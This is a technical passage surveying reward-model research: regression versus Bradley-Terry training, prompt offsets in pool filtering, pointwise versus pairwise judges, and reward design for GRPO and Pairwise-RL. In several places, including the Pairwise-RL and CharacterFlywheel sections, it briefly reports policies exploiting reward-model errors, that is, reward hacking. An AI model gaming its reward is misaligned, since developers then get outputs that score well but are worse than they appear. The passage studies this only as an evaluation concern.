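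A regression loss does penalise the wrong offset. Let e_j be the score minus the rating for answer j, and let ē be the average of these errors over the n answers to one prompt. Then

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

The first term on the right measures errors in the differences between answers. ē² is the squared gap between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. Adding c to every score for the prompt doesn't change the first term but turns ē² into (ē + c)², which is zero when c = −ē. In the example, the errors are −3 and −3 for P and 1 and 1 for Q, so the mean squared error of 5 comes entirely from the offsets. Adding 3 to P's scores and −1 to Q's reduces it to zero.

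This proof covers only the loss, and a trained network's scores may be more comparable across prompts than the loss guarantees. The network scores every prompt with the same weights, so training can't set each prompt's offset independently. Qualities that make an answer beat its rival, such as correct facts, may also make it score higher than weak answers to other prompts. Only an experiment can show how comparable Bradley-Terry scores are in practice.

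### Measuring selection from a pool

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes a protocol for such experiments. It needs a pool of answers to many prompts and an outside measure of each answer's quality, such as a human rating. The reward model scores the whole pool, the evaluator keeps a fixed highest-scoring fraction (30% in the main tests), and the result is the mean quality of the kept answers. Random selection gives a lower reference point, and selection by the quality measure itself gives an upper one. The protocol reports accuracy within prompts separately.

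When two methods keep different sets of the same size, the difference in quality has a simple form:

change in quality = share of answers exchanged × (mean quality of those added − mean quality of those removed).

The protocol also separates two reasons a model can fall short of the upper reference point. It holds the model's order within each prompt fixed and finds the best way to split the total number of kept responses among prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call the quality lost through a poor split "allocation headroom" and the remaining shortfall "ordering headroom". In the example, allocation headroom is 2 rating points and ordering headroom is zero. A prompt offset can change only the allocation.

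### Training with and without prompt means

To find out what the ē² term contributes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models that differed only in that term. One version used each prompt's correct mean rating, another used mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and a third left the term out. The training data were 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, with four rated answers each. They trained every version with five random seeds on Qwen3 base models of two sizes, and tested it on 1,123 other prompts.

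| Model size | Prompt means in training | Mean rating of selected answers | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7 billion | permuted | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7 billion | omitted | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6 billion | permuted | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 billion | omitted | 3.202 | 0.742 |

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, supplying correct means rather than omitting them raised the rating of the selected answers by 0.118 points (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection gave a rating of 2.850 and sorting by the ratings gave 3.808. The version with correct means closed about 52% of that gap, and the version without means closed about 39%. The version without means was the worst filter of the three but had the highest pair accuracy, so a developer choosing by pair accuracy would have picked it.

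The shuffled version tests whether any common anchor for the scores would be enough. A model can't predict a shuffled mean from the prompt, so its best guess for a new prompt is the overall average. At the larger size, pulling every prompt towards this average worked no better than leaving the offset free, and at the smaller size it worked slightly worse. The gain therefore came from the information in the correct means.

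A further experiment included Bradley-Terry training. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and let them select from HelpSteer's validation answers, where random selection gives about 2.83:

| Training on HelpSteer2 pairs | Mean rating of selected answers | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, correct means | 3.222 | 0.681 |
| Regression, permuted means | 3.144 | 0.664 |
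| Regression, omitted means | 3.162 | 0.650 |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 3.072 | 0.668 |
| Regression on 1 for chosen, 0 for rejected | 3.054 | 0.629 |

Ordinary regression and Bradley-Terry training ordered answers about equally well. The intervals for the gaps in pair accuracy (1.3 percentage points) and in the quality of each prompt's top-scored answer both include zero. But regression selected answers rated 0.180 points higher from the pool. HelpSteer2-Preference found similar RewardBench scores for ratings alone and preferences alone, but it couldn't have revealed such a difference this way because RewardBench never compares answers across prompts. The last row does poorly because every chosen answer counts as 1 and every rejected one as 0. Every pair therefore has a mean of 0.5, and the labels don't record whether both answers were good.

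Using the correct mean rating for each prompt helped here even though HelpSteer2's prompts differ very little in how highly people rated their answers. About 2% of the variation in its training ratings is between prompts, compared with 24% in HelpSteer. The mean still helps because it reflects the quality of the two particular answers as well as the prompt.

All these models are small. The versions with permuted and omitted means reused the training settings of the version with correct means, which may have favoured the correct-means version. The researchers searched separately for Bradley-Terry training settings, with as many trials as for regression. They lost the weights of two of the HelpSteer2-trained versions after scoring. When they used retrained copies, the three regression versions ranked in the same order, but the copies agreed with the originals on only 81% to 85% of pairs.

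### Subtracting prompt means from finished models

If prompt offsets were only noise, removing them should improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six released models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve reference answers, scored these answers, and subtracted their mean score from each real candidate's score. This method, called reference centering, cannot change the order of answers within a prompt. The researchers kept 454 of the 1,512 answers in the pool, which covered 378 HelpSteer prompts.

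| Model | Labels behind the score | Share exchanged | Rating of answers added | Rating of answers removed | Change in selected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preferences | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | preferences | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | preferences | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
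| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

Centering lowered the quality of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were in models trained on preferences, although their loss function did not train them to produce a sensible offset. The invariance argument is correct, but it doesn't imply that a Bradley-Terry model's scores are useless across prompts. Without centering, all six models selected answers rated between 3.20 and 3.33, well above the 2.83 for random selection.

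A plausible explanation for the harm is that easy prompts tend to have both good candidates and good reference answers, so subtracting the reference mean takes away points that the candidates deserved. Consistent with this, centering cost the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates between 29 and 102 of the 454 places, depending on the model. Subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean didn't help much either. When the researchers used half the prompts to choose the fraction, the best value was zero in all but one case.

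Centering caused similar losses elsewhere. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, it reduced the share of selected answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, it lowered the recall of key content for five models and made almost no difference for ArmoRM. Two general-purpose models prompted as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.098 and 0.215 points on HelpSteer.

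How useful the offset is depends on the data, however. Centring each score on those of the other answers to the same prompt lowered the correlation between scores and ratings for all seven models tested on HelpSteer. On HelpSteer2, where ratings hardly differ between prompts, it raised the correlation slightly for five of the seven.

Even when offsets are useful, they don't put scores on a stable scale. Cut-offs that kept 30% of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-offs kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. The two datasets have similar average helpfulness ratings, 2.79 and 2.87, though different annotators produced the ratings under different procedures. A developer who reuses a cut-off on new prompts could therefore keep far more data than intended.

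It is still unknown whether better selection produces a better language model. Policies trained with DPO on data filtered by raw scores showed no difference from policies trained on data filtered by centered scores. But the test was weak, because one judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on at most 27% of prompts and the other on at most 12%.

### Fitting values or differences

Some theoretical work treats the prompt's contribution to the reward as a nuisance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, consider a developer who has numerical rewards for several answers to each prompt, and ask whether a model should learn the rewards themselves or the differences between them. They assume that the true reward has two parts:

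r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x).

The model can learn f, which depends on the answer, but b, which depends only on the prompt, may be too complicated for it to represent. Value regression minimises the average of (predicted reward − observed reward)². Difference regression takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and minimises the average of (predicted reward difference − observed reward difference)², so b cancels.

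Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested these losses. For n answers to a prompt, the average squared difference between two errors is 2n/(n − 1) times the within-prompt term in the formula above. So when every prompt has the same number of answers, difference regression is the version that omits the means, and value regression is the version with correct means.

A small example shows what each type of reward model can get wrong. Suppose a model's score is a linear function of the number of relevant facts in an answer. Prompt P is easy, and short answers do well on it, while prompt Q is hard.

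| Answer | Facts | Rating | Value regression | Difference regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| P2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Q1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Q2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |

Within each prompt, one more fact adds one point, and difference regression recovers this slope exactly. Value regression also has to fit P's higher ratings. Because it can't distinguish the prompts, b biases its estimate so much that the slope becomes negative, and it orders both pairs wrongly.

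If the developer keeps half of the pool, value regression keeps both P answers, with a mean rating of 3.5, while difference regression keeps both Q answers, with a mean of 0.5. Difference regression is therefore the worse filter, even though it always finds the better answer to a prompt. A model that could distinguish the two prompts could avoid both mistakes.

Difference regression can discard useful information even when it only has to choose within prompts. If every sampled answer to P contained two facts and every answer to Q contained four, the value of a fact could not be estimated from differences within each prompt. Value regression could still estimate it by comparing P with Q, provided b were the same for both. Taking differences removes bias, but losing this information makes the estimates vary more from one dataset to the next.

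#### The guarantees

Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far each method's predictions can be from the true reward, after subtracting each prompt's average from both. When the developer chooses among M candidate scoring functions, the bounds are, up to constant factors,

value regression: 2ε + [(F² + FR)/N_x + σ²/N] log(M/δ),

difference regression: [F²/N_x + (σ² + FR)/N] log(M/δ).

Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. N_x is the number of prompts, N is the total number of answers, F is the largest score any candidate function can give, R is the largest reward, and σ² is the noise in the rewards. ε is the squared error of the best candidate function, and it is above zero only when b prevents every candidate function from matching the true reward.

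More data shrink every term except ε, which appears only in the bound for value regression. A large b can also make R much bigger than F. Difference regression divides the term with R by the number of answers instead of the number of prompts, so additional answers to the same prompts help more. Upper bounds alone don't prove that one method does better, but the researchers also construct a case in which value regression keeps choosing worse answers, while difference regression, given enough prompts, almost certainly finds the best ones.

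For linear models like the one in the fact-counting example, which method has the better bound depends on how large b is and on whether the answers to each prompt differ in the respects that matter.

#### The experiments

A simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers per prompt shows the trade-off. The true value of an answer depends on which of two groups it belongs to, and answers from one group are rare for any given prompt. Regret is the reward of the best available answer minus the reward of the chosen one. The table gives the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so a positive number means difference regression did better.

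| Share of answers from the rare group | No prompt term | Prompt term of size 0.25 | Size 0.5 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |

Value regression wins by a wide margin only when no prompt has answers from both groups. With even a few comparisons between the groups, its largest lead is 0.004, and a modest prompt term reverses it. At least in this simulation, difference regression is the safer choice for picking one answer per prompt. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies can mix the two losses and choose the weights by testing on held-out prompts. This came close to the better method everywhere except in the 0% row, where held-out differences can't be used to measure how the groups compare.

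In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained linear scorers on that model's internal representations, using rewards from three released reward models as labels. With at least 64 labelled answers per training prompt, difference regression had lower regret than value regression for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few human datasets have close to 64 labelled answers per prompt. The result also may not carry over to human ratings because the labels came from reward models. Two of these were Skywork models, whose preference training leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, a version of difference regression trained on binary preferences guided a search to more correct final answers than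 value regression did.

### Nuisance or information

The two papers disagree less than their treatment of the prompt term b(x) suggests, because they study different decisions. Lee and colleagues judge a model by the answer it picks for each prompt. All candidates for a prompt share the same b(x), so it can't affect which one is best, and fitting it can only interfere with learning to rank the answers or help indirectly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski judge a model by which answers it keeps from a pool of answers to different prompts, where b(x) helps determine which answers are worth more.

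Their results on pair accuracy also partly agree. In the HelpSteer experiment, the models that learned only differences ordered answers slightly better at both sizes, as expected from the theory when the prompt term is hard to fit. The larger model trained on HelpSteer2 also ordered held-out pairs better without the means (0.77 against 0.74), but it ordered HelpSteer's answers better with them.

A prompt's mean rating can also be misleading in a filter. If one prompt got harsher annotators, its low ratings would be weak evidence about the quality of its answers, and an evaluation based on the same ratings would reward a model for copying the harshness. This can't be fully ruled out for HelpSteer, because only one person rated each answer. The IFEval result doesn't have this problem because a program checked the answers, and centering lowered quality there too.

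### Models trained on both kinds of label

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide little direct evidence about models trained on both pairwise preferences and scalar ratings. They examined two, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B, whose developers combined a Bradley-Terry loss with regression on HelpSteer2's ratings. Neither model was in the centering test, and they give no figure for the quality of the answers Nemotron would select.

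They instead report the share of score variation that lies between prompts. This share would be 1 if all answers to a prompt had the same score, and about 0 if their scores were no more alike than those of answers to different prompts.

| Scores or ratings | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Range of all released models listed | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

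On HelpSteer2, Nemotron has the lowest share of the seventeen models listed and so comes closest to the human ratings. The regression term could explain this, but so could training on the same dataset, since Nemotron's share on HelpSteer is as high as that of most other models. Neither share measures how well Nemotron would filter data, because stretching the high scores changes the share without changing which answers a filter keeps.

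ArmoRM gives weak evidence about combining ratings and preferences in stages. Its helpfulness head, trained on ratings, has a share of 0.51 on HelpSteer2, while its combined score, which uses a gating layer trained on preferences, has a share of 0.81. The gating layer could raise or lower all the scores for a prompt, so preference training may have widened the differences between prompts. The centering test used only the helpfulness head.

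The invariance argument suggests how each way of combining the losses affects the offsets. Bradley-Terry training after regression can shift them, just as it overwrote the rating scale in HelpSteer2-Preference. If both losses apply to a single score at the same time, the regression term ties the offset to the mean rating. In SMORM, only the rating head's offset is tied this way, which is a reason to filter a pool with that head even where the preference head has higher pair accuracy. Testing this would only require scoring the same pool with each head and comparing the ratings of the answers each head keeps.

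## Costs and uses in selection and policy training

A reward model only has to score each answer once to filter a pool of answers. It can also compare answers with each other when a developer wants the best of N answers to one prompt, or a reward for each during training, but the number of comparisons can grow much faster than N.

### Counting the queries

| Method | Queries | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
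| Score each output | N | 8 | 64 |
| Compare each output with one fixed reference | N | 8 | 64 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Compare every pair in one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 | 4,032 |

Comparing each pair in both orders to reduce position bias also doubles the number of queries for a knockout or a fixed reference. A knockout needs few queries but more waiting, because 64 outputs take six rounds and each round depends on the one before. Each of the other methods can run all its queries at the same time.

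A comparison also takes more compute than a score because the model has to read two outputs. If it compares every pair of 64 outputs in both orders, it reads each output 126 times. Some comparators avoid most of this computation. The one in *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) runs a large image network once per image and uses a small network on top to compare the pairs.

Written reasoning, which scalar-head models don't produce, multiplies the compute needed. The J1 judges' reasoning settled at about 350 tokens per score and 500 per comparison. At those lengths, scoring 64 outputs takes about 22,000 tokens, while comparing every pair in both orders takes about 2 million.

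Generating step-by-step reasoning before a score doesn't always help. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a prompted judge on 300 prompts with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised the output from 6 tokens per score to 287, but accuracy fell from 39% to 35%. This difference of about 12 prompts is weak evidence of harm and shows no sign of a benefit.

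### Ranking a whole list in one query

A model that reads all the outputs together needs only one query. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with 8 billion parameters. It reads a principle (a written description of what counts as good), a prompt and a list of outputs. It then reasons about them, scores each output and ranks them from best to worst.

Four language models produced the judge's training labels by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and ranking the list, and an algorithm then looked for an order that most of them supported. Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for matching the resulting scores and order, with a larger penalty for reversing two answers of very different quality. The reward also depended on whether the judge's scores agreed with its own ranking, which discourages the contradictions that can arise when a model learns to score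 and compare in separate queries.

Yu and colleagues tested the model on 1,002 ranked lists, which contain 31,806 pairs:

| Model | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| RewardAnything, trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| RewardAnything, without written reasoning | 73.9 |

The labels for this test came from the same kind of agreement among language models, though two people checked each ranking. Part of the 10.6-point gain over the base model may therefore come from learning how those models judge. The drop after training on pairs may have occurred because training on lists teaches finer distinctions, as Yu and colleagues believe, or because the pair-trained version had never seen a list and struggled with them.

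Scoring a list of answers in one query can take a lot of compute. A list of 64 answers with 500 tokens each is 32,000 tokens long, and the model has to process them all together. An answer's score can also depend on the other answers in the list, as it can in pairwise mode.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Landesberg's main experiment shows how a judge can seem accurate and still choose badly. The judge was GPT-5, a general-purpose model with no reward-model training. It was prompted to score answers one at a time from 0 to 100, and it scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions, so many of the answers were close in quality. The reference scores, from 0 to 1, came with the released data, and Landesberg took them as given.

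The study measures success by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random choices).

Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.7425. A judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of zero, and one that always picks the 0.70 answer has a recovery of −27%.

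GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess when there is a single best answer.

Differences between prompts account for most of the overall correlation of 0.47. About 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores lies between prompts. Given these shares, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 to the correlation. The remaining 0.41 would help a filter that compares answers across prompts but can't help choose between answers to the same prompt.

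Ties made the choice even harder. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Landesberg attributes much of the loss to this coarse scale, but a simulation in the same study suggests that the number of levels isn't the main problem. With a fixed amount of noise, going from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. GPT-5 had about 20 levels available but often gave similar answers the same score.

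On a sample of 500 of these prompts, the recovery of five other prompted judges ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the overall correlation is higher than the correlation within prompts, so it overstates how well the judge can choose between responses to the same prompt. The loss depends heavily on the judge. Two of the five recovered about as little as GPT-5, and the other three recovered at least twice as much. Scalar-head models would avoid the problem of ties because they rarely produce them, but their overall correlation can be misleading for the same reason.

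#### What comparisons recovered

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly on 7,000 pairs. It could choose either answer or declare a tie.

| GPT-5's query | Ties | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties as half correct | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from pairs that the judge, GPT-5, had scored as ties. In 3,662 of these pairs, one answer was better according to the reference. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore detect many differences that its scores didn't show. The recovery figures include 500 easy pairs with one deliberately bad answer, which raise the results.

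The advantage disappeared when Landesberg compared all six pairs among four answers:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all six comparisons | Recovery from four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full set of comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many for GPT-5, yet led to worse selections. But these tests are too small to establish that scoring selects better answers. Both judges did better with four comparisons than with six. Since the extra two should normally add information, chance probably affects the results. GPT-5's recovery from scores is also nearly four times its figure in the main experiment, which suggests that the prompts or reference scores differed.

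Scoring each answer several times can also break ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%, but it took 20 queries per prompt instead of four. An adaptive version scored every answer once and rescored the top two only if their scores were close. In a simulation, this reached 51.0% with 7.7 queries per prompt, so most of the extra queries added little accuracy.

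### Rewards for a group of outputs

In policy training, the reward model's choice of a winner isn't enough, because the algorithm needs a number for every sampled output. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and rescales their rewards as in *IRPM*'s training:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

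Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the mean also removes any prompt offset.

In pointwise mode, the reward is simply the score. In pairwise mode, a developer can compare all the outputs in the group and use each one's win rate. Suppose the policy writes four answers, and the comparisons always agree with the scores:

| Answer | Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
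|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 7.0 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.34 |
| L | 6.9 | 0.58 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| M | 6.8 | 0.52 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| N | 3.0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

Both methods rank the answers in the same order, but they train the policy differently. Training on the scores makes M more likely because it is nearly as good as the best answer, whereas training on the win rates makes it less likely because two answers beat it, however narrowly.

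The reward from comparisons also depends on which rivals the policy samples. If an answer with a score of 7.2 replaces N, L's score remains 6.9, but its win rate falls from 2/3 to 1/3. GRPO's normalisation makes the advantage from scores depend on the rivals too, so L's advantage falls from 0.58 to −0.51. Outside such an algorithm, an answer's score stays the same from one group to the next, unlike its win rate. If no comparison ends in a tie, the average win rate in a group is always one half, so it can't be used to tell whether the policy is improving.

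*ReinDriveGen* uses win rates to train a video generator for driving scenes. The generator makes 16 videos of each scene. For each vehicle, the comparator judges the image regions that show it in all 120 pairs of videos. A region wins only if its probability of being better exceeds 0.85. A video's reward is the average win rate of its regions, with more weight on larger vehicles.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues chose comparisons because separate scores can turn negligible differences into large training signals. In the example, all four scores lie within 0.4 points of each other after the 7.2 replaces N, but the advantages range from −1.18 to 1.52. Win rates alone wouldn't solve the problem, since a small but consistent difference still produces a winner. The 0.85 threshold helps by filtering out comparisons in which the model's confidence is low.

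A listwise model can score every answer in the group in one query. Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything this way to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts. They gave RewardAnything a written principle that favored gentle refusals of harmful requests and fewer refusals of safe ones. They report that this produced better answers than the same training with a Skywork scalar-head model. The Skywork model had learned fixed preferences and wasn't built to follow a written principle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading answers together.

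#### Comparing neighbours in a ring

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reduces the number of comparisons by arranging the outputs in a ring. A generative reward model compares each output with the next, and the last with the first, so N outputs need N comparisons. Each output appears once in the first position and once in the second, which partly offsets position bias.

The ring makes the reward depend even more on the draw. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, and C than D, the judge is always right, and the reward is the number of wins:

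| Arrangement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in the order A, B, C, D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring in the order A, C, B, D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neither ring recovers the full ranking, and B and C get different rewards depending on their neighbours. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returns to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. Its judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the HelpSteer3 method, reasons about two answers, ranks them, and gives each a helpfulness score. Each comparison therefore also estimates how much more helpful one answer is than the other.

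If a reward model sees only part of an output, training may not constrain the rest. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the reward model read only the final answers, and the policy's hidden reasoning grew rapidly during training. The developers added a reward for outputs shorter than the others in their group, and a further conciseness bonus for high-quality answers only.

### Training against a fixed reference

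If each answer is compared with a fixed reference for its prompt, its reward doesn't depend on which other answers were sampled. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) use this approach in a method called Pairwise-RL. They trained a generative reward model on 261,760 human preference pairs to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. During policy training, the model compares each new answer with the reference in both orders, and the reward is the average of the two probabilities that the new answer is better. An answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5. Scoring N answers takes 2N queries, which are short because the model doesn't write any reasoning.

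With an in-house language model of 70 billion parameters, Pairwise-RL raised the overall score on internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3, compared with ordinary training by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. On eight public benchmarks, it did better on six and worse on two:

| Benchmark | PPO with pointwise scores | Pairwise-RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | 50.2 | 54.2 | +4.0 |
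| GPQA | 52.1 | 55.1 | +3.0 |
| IFEval | 84.3 | 86.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.1 | 74.9 | +0.8 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 | +0.4 |
| C-Eval | 88.3 | 88.4 | +0.1 |
| BBH | 90.5 | 90.0 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.4 | 45.9 | −1.5 |

The average gain on the public benchmarks is about 1.1 points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to more accurate judgements and less reward hacking. However, the two methods also differ in the design of the reward model and in the range of the reward, which is capped at 1 for a probability but unbounded for a scalar score. A pointwise model could provide a bounded reward by applying σ to the difference between the new answer's score and the reference's. The experiment lacks that baseline, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from reading both answers together.

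The choice of reference matters because the reward flattens out far from it. Suppose two answers have Bradley-Terry scores one point apart. If they are 0 and 1 point above the reference, their rewards are 0.500 and 0.731. If they are 4 and 5 points above it, their rewards are 0.982 and 0.993, a difference that gives the policy only a weak training signal toward the better answer.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a smaller model. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from the language model before reinforcement learning and used a pointwise reward model to choose the reference:

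| Reference | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better references helped up to a point. The researchers suspect that beyond 30 samples, the highest-scoring answers increasingly exploit errors in the pointwise model. They attribute the advantage of using the worst of five answers over a random one to its more consistent quality, which keeps the meaning of the reward stable across prompts. The differences are small, and each setting has only one reported result. The method also still needs pointwise scores to choose the references.

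### Scores for training, comparisons for evaluation

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built a pointwise scalar model and a scalar comparator from Llama 3.1 70B and trained both on preference pairs. The pointwise scores guide reinforcement learning, and the developers use both models to calculate each new version's win rate against the previous one.

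The stated reasons for using both the pointwise model and the comparator in evaluation are to limit reward hacking and to choose between versions more reliably. A policy trained on the pointwise model's scores may learn to exploit that model's errors, which would also raise the policy's win rate when the same model evaluates it. The comparator can reveal this if it doesn't share those errors. Using it is also practical here, since evaluation compares only two answers per prompt. But the two models have the same base and similar training data, so they probably share many weaknesses.

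The scores also give the training algorithm more information. In a live test on users, GRPO, which uses the scores of all the sampled answers, raised a measure of how widely people engaged with the characters by 1.52% compared with an online version of DPO. The scores were less useful for finding difficult prompts, because longer conversations scored lower. Choosing prompts by average score therefore selected four times too many romantic and role-playing conversations, so Nie and colleagues instead look for prompts whose answers vary widely in score.

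Version 12 shows why the developers check more than one reward model. Its win rate was 70.7% according to a reward model trained on conversations with the public, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. When Meta released it, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and the breadth hardly changed. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The two reward models had different training data, so their disagreement supports using a second evaluator but doesn't show that it has to be pairwise.
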